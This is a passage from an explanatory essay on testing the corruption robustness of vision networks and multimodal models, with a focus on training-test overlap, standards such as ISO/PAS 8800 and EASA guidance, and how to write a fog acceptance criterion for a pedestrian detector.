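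The comparison slightly favours the networks. Each participant appears to have seen two of the six distortions, which leaves about six people per distortion, while the network column shows the best of 16. That could account for a 3-point lead on Vertical Lines, but not a 35-point lead on Luminance Checkerboard.

Training may also have prepared some networks for the distortions that hide parts of the picture. The two networks with the highest overall scores, both from the EVA family, learned partly by reconstructing hidden patches of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this helped with Stickers and Geometric Shapes. BEiT-v2, which trained in a similar way, scored 43.8% on Stickers, nearly twice the score of a CLIP network of similar size. However, it scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so learning to reconstruct patches can't be the whole explanation.

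The networks also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images that a network and a person both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each is right on 60% of images, pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they agree on 64% of images, κ is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images, but the networks' values stayed below about 0.45.

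One likely difference is that networks use the background. Some vision transformers recognised objects that the stickers had almost completely covered, probably from the scenery still visible around them. This ability could make a street detector miss a pedestrian in an unusual place.

LAION-C uses distortions, such as mosaics, that don't occur on the road, so a high score on it is only indirect evidence of how a network will perform there. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected input, and accept that its distortions must be highly artificial to be new to a web-trained network. But the more artificial a distortion is, the less reason there is to expect that networks that fail on it will also fail in sleet or low sun. Checking this would require comparing LAION-C results with performance in real conditions, as Agnihotri and colleagues did for synthetic weather.

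### Near-duplicates and whole styles

Researchers can find blurred pictures in LAION, but to measure how much those pictures contribute to a network's score, they have to remove them and train again. Two studies of CLIP did this for drawings, paintings and similar images, and their results appear at first to conflict.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. CLIP was right on about 69% of drawings with a duplicate in its training data, and on about 35% of those with no similar image there. The duplicates may not have caused this gap, since popular subjects may be both common online and easy to draw recognisably. The researchers therefore took a collection of about 200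 million images, removed the 8.3 million that were closer to a test drawing than anything in the ImageNet training set was, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14% on the drawings. CLIP's lead over such a network was therefore about 36 points, of which close matches explained about 5.

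The cleaned collection still contained millions of other drawings and paintings, and a drawing of a cat may help a network recognise a drawing of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all images of this kind in a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They then trained versions of CLIP on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned test sets.

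| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The researchers estimated that only 8% to 14% of the images in the random sample were clear renditions, yet the model trained on that sample nearly matched the one trained with 13 million renditions.

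Together, the studies support the distinction between reused images and reused transformations. Removing near-copies of the test items had little effect, but removing the style shared by the training and test images had a large effect.

Neither study tested blur, noise or fog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected the 2024 result to hold for other kinds of image, but left testing this to later work. A similar experiment on blur would be harder, because blur is a matter of degree and a classifier would need a threshold for how much blur counts.

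### Networks trained on generated images

Another way to limit exposure is to train a network on pictures that contain fewer corruptions. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, examined networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text descriptions. They averaged accuracy over ten corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five from a related benchmark that accounts for the distance to each object.

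| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 14.4% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 45.6% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 23.5% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 49.9% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain common corruptions and generated ones do not. In the first two pairs, the networks trained on generated images are also much worse on clean images, so the corruption scores alone prove little. The last pair is more informative because SynCLR is better on clean images and still worse on corrupted ones. (Its final layer trained on real ImageNet photographs.)

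The results on individual corruptions complicate the explanation. SynCLR trailed MoCo v3 by 6 to 14 points on the five ImageNet-C corruptions (shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression). It matched or slightly beat MoCo v3 on the other five, which included out-of-focus blur, motion blur and fog. Generated pictures may contain plenty of fog and soft focus but little noise or compression damage, though that wouldn't explain why SynCLR fell behind on only one of the two versions of motion blur.

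Two further experiments fit the exposure account better. CLIP trained on a mix of real and generated images kept 52% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions, the same as with real images alone, compared with 31% with generated images alone. This agrees with the finding that a modest share of examples is enough. Another network kept 42% when the requests to the image generator gave only a class name, 44% when they were detailed captions, and 54% when they used a set of standard phrases written for CLIP. Those phrases include requests for blurry, pixelated and JPEG-damaged photos, which may be why they helped.

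Singh and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, for example by adding noise and compression to the generated images. Generated images also don't always reduce robustness, since Siedel and colleagues used them in a method that improved it.

Web-trained models can still fail these tests. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists ImageNet-C scores for a CLIP model from 55.0% on brightness to 13.0% on Gaussian noise, averaging 25.7%. Exposure may explain some of this gap, since dim and bright photographs are common online and strong, even noise is probably rarer. However, brightness is also one of the easiest corruptions for networks without web training.

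### Multimodal models in 2026

LAION-C was used to test two multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. Newer tests mostly reuse familiar corruptions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 19 types in the style of ImageNet-C and acknowledges that natural or mixed damage may be closer to some real uses. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also tests with an adapted version of the ImageNet-C approach.

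*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers the widest range of transformations, testing 11 open models under 133 settings. On a set of general questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down reduced it by 10.3 points, and the worst resampling and stretching reduced it by up to 34.

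Exposure could explain part of this pattern, since dark photographs are common online and upside-down ones are rare. Saxena and colleagues suspect another cause. Most of these models cut a picture into small patches, which glass blur and stretching would scramble but a change of brightness would leave intact. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't vary the training data. Some of the errors may be correct answers, because the test keeps the original answer even when mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about left and right.

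Saxena and colleagues recommend training future models on heavy resampling, stretching, flips and blur. This may well fix the weakness, but it would also make the same transformations much less useful for testing those models.

A multimodal model can also pass an invariance test by ignoring the image. On a set of harder, exam-style questions, removing the image lowered the models' accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on the general questions. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss of accuracy from corruption by the loss from removing the image. Very low accuracy on clean images causes a similar problem. In *BRUCE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean images from a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, so corruption could not lower its score.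 Guessing would normally score higher, so the 0% may reflect a problem with the answer format.

If a developer can't say what data a model was trained on, an assessor might ask the model which conditions reduce its accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested this approach with 27 open and 6 proprietary models. The study showed each model example questions at one level of damage, asked what percentage of such questions it would answer correctly, and compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual one. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would reduce their accuracy, but 23 overestimated the drop.

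GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses much better than the open models did, but their predictions were still 2 and 3 points further from the truth than a simple estimate based on the average loss of other models. An assessor without access to the training data would learn more from other models' test results than from asking the model, and more still from testing the model itself.

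## What this means for acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is a pass-or-fail condition that a system must meet before release or certification. To turn the relation "the boxes must not move under fog" into a criterion, someone must decide how thick the fog may be, how many violations to tolerate and how many photographs to test. Given the training experiments, they must also decide how much a pass should count if the detector was trained on the same fog. Published proposals and standards help with the first three decisions but offer little guidance on the fourth.

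### Using people to set the limits

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, decide how strong a transformation may be by measuring people. Their principle is that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's decision either. They turn this into two requirements for a classifier:

- *Correctness-preservation* means that the classifier is at least as accurate on transformed images as on the originals. Checking it requires labels.
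- *Prediction-preservation* means that the classifier keeps its original answer as often under the transformation as it does when an image barely changes. Checking it requires no labels, so this is an invariance relation with a statistical pass mark.

Both apply only up to a limit on how much the image has visibly changed. The limit can't simply be a setting of the transformation, because the same setting affects different photographs differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore use an existing measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for an image as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image degrades. The visual change is

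Δ = 1 − VIF

and it counts as 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture.

Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a library for image augmentation, and chose eight after comparing them with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each of the eight, they made 1,000 pairs of original and transformed photographs. About 2,000 people recruited online judged whether the images showed a car, seeing each one for a fifth of a second. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the amount at which people became significantly less accurate or less consistent.

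| Transformation (ImageNet photographs) | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of the limits are high, which means people still recognised cars in pictures that had lost most of their measured quality. For contrast, the correctness limit is far above the prediction limit, but this may be partly noise, since the order was reversed on the small CIFAR-10 images (0.63 for correctness and 0.86 for prediction).

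The limits also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Fog is not among the eight transformations, so the maker of the street detector would need a new experiment with its own kind of photographs. The experiment would be fairly small, since each of the eight transformations took 5,000 judgements of transformed images, or less than 17 minutes of viewing time in total.

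Hu and colleagues checked 13 trained networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The pass rule was very strict, however. Write g for the shortfall, meaning accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the transformed images, and σ for the uncertainty in g. A network passes if

g + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, g was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The left side is then 0.0145, so the network failed. To pass with the same σ, it would have had to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals. It was right on 99.5% of the originals, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough. The shortfalls on ImageNet photographs were mostly half a percentage point or less, which describes these networks better than the fact that they all failed. A workable criterion needs a margin, and ResNet-50 would pass if the criterion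 allowed a shortfall of 2 percentage points.

A classifier that always answers "car" would meet the prediction-preservation requirement, as it would any invariance relation. Real networks can also do well on one requirement and badly on the other. Among seven networks tested on compressed CIFAR-10 images, one that combined AugMix with adversarial training came second on correctness-preservation and last on prediction-preservation.

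The human limits make the test fair by excluding conditions such as fog too thick for anyone to see through, but they don't stop a developer from training on the test. Hu and colleagues treat the network as a black box, so they don't consider its training when judging whether it passes. They say the failures are unsurprising because the networks had not trained on data covering the tolerated range, and suggest that augmentation over this range might let a network pass. Developers could easily try this, because the test transformations come from a public augmentation library and a public benchmark. Such training would be appropriate for a camera's own compression, but if a network had trained on imitation frost, passing a test that uses it would be weak evidence that the network can handle real frost.

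### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a publicly available specification for safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a network that detects traffic signs. The requirements Hawkins lists from the specification include a pass/fail criterion for every test case and tests that adequately cover the system's range of inputs. None of the listed requirements mentions metamorphic tests or requires different transformations in training and testing.

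The worked example shows how the problem can go unnoticed in a careful process. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in every listed condition, including low, medium and high fog. The developers fill gaps in the data with synthetic images, using "simple mathematical models for fog". People who took no part in the development then create the verification data, and they too add synthetic haze where they can't obtain real images. The chosen network stays above 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

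This test is meant to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. But Hawkins doesn't describe any measurement of drivers or say whether the haze and the training fog came from different formulas. Two independent teams could easily pick the same formula from the same library. Using separate staff protects against a developer who chooses convenient test images, but not against this overlap.

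ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation, such as when a camera can't see through fog. In Hawkins's example, it guides the safety analysis that produces the network's requirements. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, does describe metamorphic testing, but a technical report only offers guidance.

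Aviation guidance is more explicit about test data. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants for separate training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, the test set should have "no common data point" with the other two and should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. The rule against shared data points still allows a developer to apply the same fog function to training and test images, as long as the original runway photographs are different.

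EASA suggests using augmentation to fill gaps in the data and names fog and snow as conditions for robustness tests. It also suggests that developers search for inputs that fool the network, add them to the data and retrain, much as DeepTest did. These suggestions are reasonable, but an applicant could follow all of them and still produce a circular test.

EASA's guidance also recommends checking that the training and test sets have similar characteristics. That check is appropriate for estimating ordinary performance, but a held-out family has to differ from the training data. EASA separately asks for test cases from outside the expected range of inputs, so held-out families could be included among those cases.

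The law is less specific than the guidance. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no pass mark, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

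Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act relies on their own safety laws to take up its requirements. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA has also put out for consultation a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more automated systems. The aviation rules are therefore still open to change, and adding a sentence that extends the independence requirement from data points to transformations would close much of the gap.

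### Disclosing the training transformations

The easiest remedy is for the developer to disclose every transformation used in training and tuning, along with the software version, the range of strengths and the share of images affected. An applicant who follows EASA's guidance should already have most of this information, because under that guidance every operation on the data should be reproducible and the tools should be under version control. Hawkins likewise has developers log their training decisions. The main drawback is that a company may regard its training recipe as a commercial secret, but it could show the list to the assessor in confidence.

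Disclosure works less well if the developer started from a network that someone else trained on web images. For reused networks, EASA asks applicants to check whether adequate documentation exists. If it doesn't, the assessor has to assume that the network was trained on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

A list of augmentation names can also mislead. Mintun and colleagues found that including "solarize", an edit that inverts part of an image's brightness range, brought training schemes closer to impulse noise, because both insert bright pixels. An assessor who scanned the list for the word "noise" would miss this. The minimal sample distance can flag such pairs. With 100,000 sampled augmentations and 100 images, as in the original experiments, calculating it takes about 10 million passes through a network. This requires modest compute for tiny images but a substantial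 amount for full-size camera frames.

No theory specifies how close a training augmentation must be to the test transformation for the test to count as familiar. The assessor could use the distance between two fog functions from different libraries as a threshold, and treat the test as familiar if any training augmentation is closer than that. A large distance is weaker evidence that the test is unfamiliar, because the distance measure predicted errors poorly for some corruptions, including brightness and JPEG compression.

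### Holding families out

A held-out family gives better evidence than disclosure alone, but the developer can't train on it. If training on synthetic rain helps the detector on wet roads, forbidding it could make the car more dangerous. This is a serious objection, because an assessor shouldn't accept a worse product to get a cleaner test.

One answer is to test the training recipe as well as the final detector. Suppose the developer has six families of augmentation. It trains six extra networks, each with one family left out, and tests each network on the family it missed. These tests show how well the recipe works on a family left out of training. The developer still trains the final detector on all six families. Yin and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment used this method but left out single corruptions instead of families.

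This method requires six more training runs, which may be too many for a very large network. Shorter runs or a smaller network would need less compute, but the results would be less representative. The car also uses a different network from the ones tested, so the final detector still needs its own tests for accuracy and under real conditions.

Deciding where one family ends and another begins is a judgement, but an experiment can inform it. Train one network on transformation A and another on B, test both on B, and calculate

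transfer from A to B = (score after training on A − score before) / (score after training on B − score before)

A value near 1 means that training on A prepares a network for B almost as well as training on B itself. In the blur experiment of Vasiljevic and colleagues, transfer from camera shake to strong defocus was (82.4 − 61.0) / (87.9 − 61.0) ≈ 0.80, and transfer in the other direction was 0.54. In the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, transfer from uniform noise to salt-and-pepper noise was close to 0.

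An assessor might treat B as held out only if the transfer to B from every training transformation is below 0.2. The 0.2 threshold is still a judgement, but the developer and the assessor can write it down before the test and apply it consistently. They should also measure transfer with the product's transformation strengths and training method, since both can change the result.

Reporting results for each family, instead of an average, prevents a large gain on noise from hiding a loss on fog. But requiring a pass on every family makes a good detector more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. To reduce this risk, the assessor can use more photographs per family, which makes each result more reliable, or set the limits to allow for the number of tests.

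### Labels and real conditions

Requiring accuracy alongside invariance mainly adds the work of labelling the clear photographs. The same labels apply to the foggy copies, unless the fog completely hides a pedestrian.

Using a test set recorded in real conditions is the most direct way to avoid relying on a proxy, and usually the most expensive. Such test sets are hard to avoid for fog, since scores in synthetic fog correlated only weakly (0.349) with scores in real fog in the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues. If a detector misses about 5% of pedestrians, measuring this rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 independent pedestrians, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 1,800. A hundred frames of the same person crossing the road provide little more information than one frame, so the team has to record many separate drives.

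The synthetic test is useful even with a large set of real foggy photographs. It can place the same fog on thousands of scenes, including ones that nobody has photographed in fog, and it can run overnight on every new software version, so it can reveal a sudden regression between real-world tests. The real photographs are still needed to check whether the synthetic results hold in real fog.

When a condition is too rare for even a small real test set, the manufacturer can narrow its claim. Hawkins mentions that verification might lead to a requirement for the system to operate "only up to a certain level of fog". This limit makes the car less useful, and the car must reliably recognise when the fog is too thick. A regulator could instead approve the system for limited use while the manufacturer collects recordings, but passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk in the meantime.

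### Repeated attempts

Held-out tests wear out with use. Even if the assessor keeps the images secret and reports only pass or fail, each verdict tells the developer something. In the invented Bayes example, a detector that isn't robust to real fog passes an unfamiliar synthetic test with probability 0.2. If a developer submits five versions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

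1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A robust detector would almost certainly pass at least once in five attempts. The probability of real robustness after a pass is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67) ≈ 0.39

compared with 0.67 after a pass on a single attempt. This calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from the failures. If the assessor also reveals which family caused a failure, the developer can train on it, and the next pass will be worth even less.

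EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may require a new, independent test set. The same reasoning applies to transformations. An assessor can limit the number of attempts and replace a family of transformations once its results have influenced training. The developer can then train on the retired family. But someone has to keep inventing relevant transformations and collecting real images, which a small assessment body may struggle to afford.

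### What a failed test still shows

A failure can still be useful after training on the transformation. In the same invented example, a detector trained on the fog function fails with probability 0.05 if it is robust to real fog and 0.1 if it isn't. After a failure,

P(robust | fail) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18

A failure therefore lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.18, whereas a pass barely changes it. A failure also gives the engineers a specific photograph to investigate. If a detector trained on exactly this kind of fog no longer detects a pedestrian whom people can still see clearly, the training may have been too short, the labels may be wrong, or a later software change may have undone the benefit.

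There is a good case for keeping the familiar test as an early screen, because it is cheap and needs only ordinary photographs. Engineers can fix a detector that fails before anyone spends money on test drives in fog. A detector that passes then moves on to the tests that can provide evidence of robustness.

### Rewriting a fog criterion

The criterion "detections must not change under synthetic fog" doesn't specify the fog function, its strength or how much the bounding boxes may change, and it includes no condition on accuracy or training.

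A better version for the street detector might read as follows, with invented numbers. In practice, the numbers should come from a safety analysis like the one in Hawkins's example. That analysis starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for braking distance and frame rate to arrive at a requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

1. The criterion covers pedestrians up to 50 metres away, in daylight fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, as recorded by the production camera. It supports no claim about night, snow or thicker fog.
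2. The developer discloses all transformations used in training and tuning, with their strengths, and the origin of any pretrained network. The assessor treats a transformation as seen if the developer can't rule it out.
3. On 3,000 new photographs with the developer's own synthetic fog, no more than 2% may violate the invariance relation, with the largest permitted box distance set at 0.3. The fog is no thicker than the level at which people begin to miss pedestrians. A failure means rejection, and a pass earns no credit for real fog.
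4. After training ends, the assessor draws four families at random from a list of relevant road conditions, leaving out any that the disclosure or the similarity check marks as seen. No more than 4% of photographs may violate the relation in any one family, and the report gives each result separately.
5. The detector finds at least 97% of labelled pedestrians in clear photographs and at least 94% under each transformation. It returns no more than one false box per 100 images.
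6. In real fog, the assessor tests 1,000 labelled pedestrians, with no more than 25 from any one drive. The result must show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of them.
7. If the developer retrains the detector in response to any of these results, the assessor replaces the families and the foggy drives that influenced the change.

To meet the real-fog condition, the detector could miss at most 38 of the 1,000 pedestrians if they were independent, because 50 misses would also be consistent with a true miss rate slightly above 5%. Pedestrians from the same drive share the same fog and light, so the uncertainty is larger and the assessor should set the limit below 38.

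The held-out condition supports only a modest claim, since a detector that passes all four tests could still fail on up to 53% of the families on the list. Drawing more families would lower this bound, but it would require more tests and make a good detector more likely to fail at least one.

Suppose a detector trained on synthetic fog violates the relation on 0.5% of photographs with that fog. It would easily pass the original criterion. In the new tests, it meets the accuracy requirements and passes three of the four held-out families, but it violates the relation on 9% of photographs with simulated low sun. In real fog, it misses 61 of the 1,000 pedestrians. The assessor rejects it for both reasons.

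The developer might respond by adding real foggy photographs and the low-sun simulation to the training data. The assessor would then move low sun to the list of seen transformations, draw another family to replace it, and use recordings from new foggy drives for the next attempt. If the detector passed in real fog but failed on the new family, the assessor would have to decide whether the condition that family simulates matters on the roads where the car will drive. A restriction might be enough if the condition is rare and the car can recognise it, but not if drivers meet it every winter morning.
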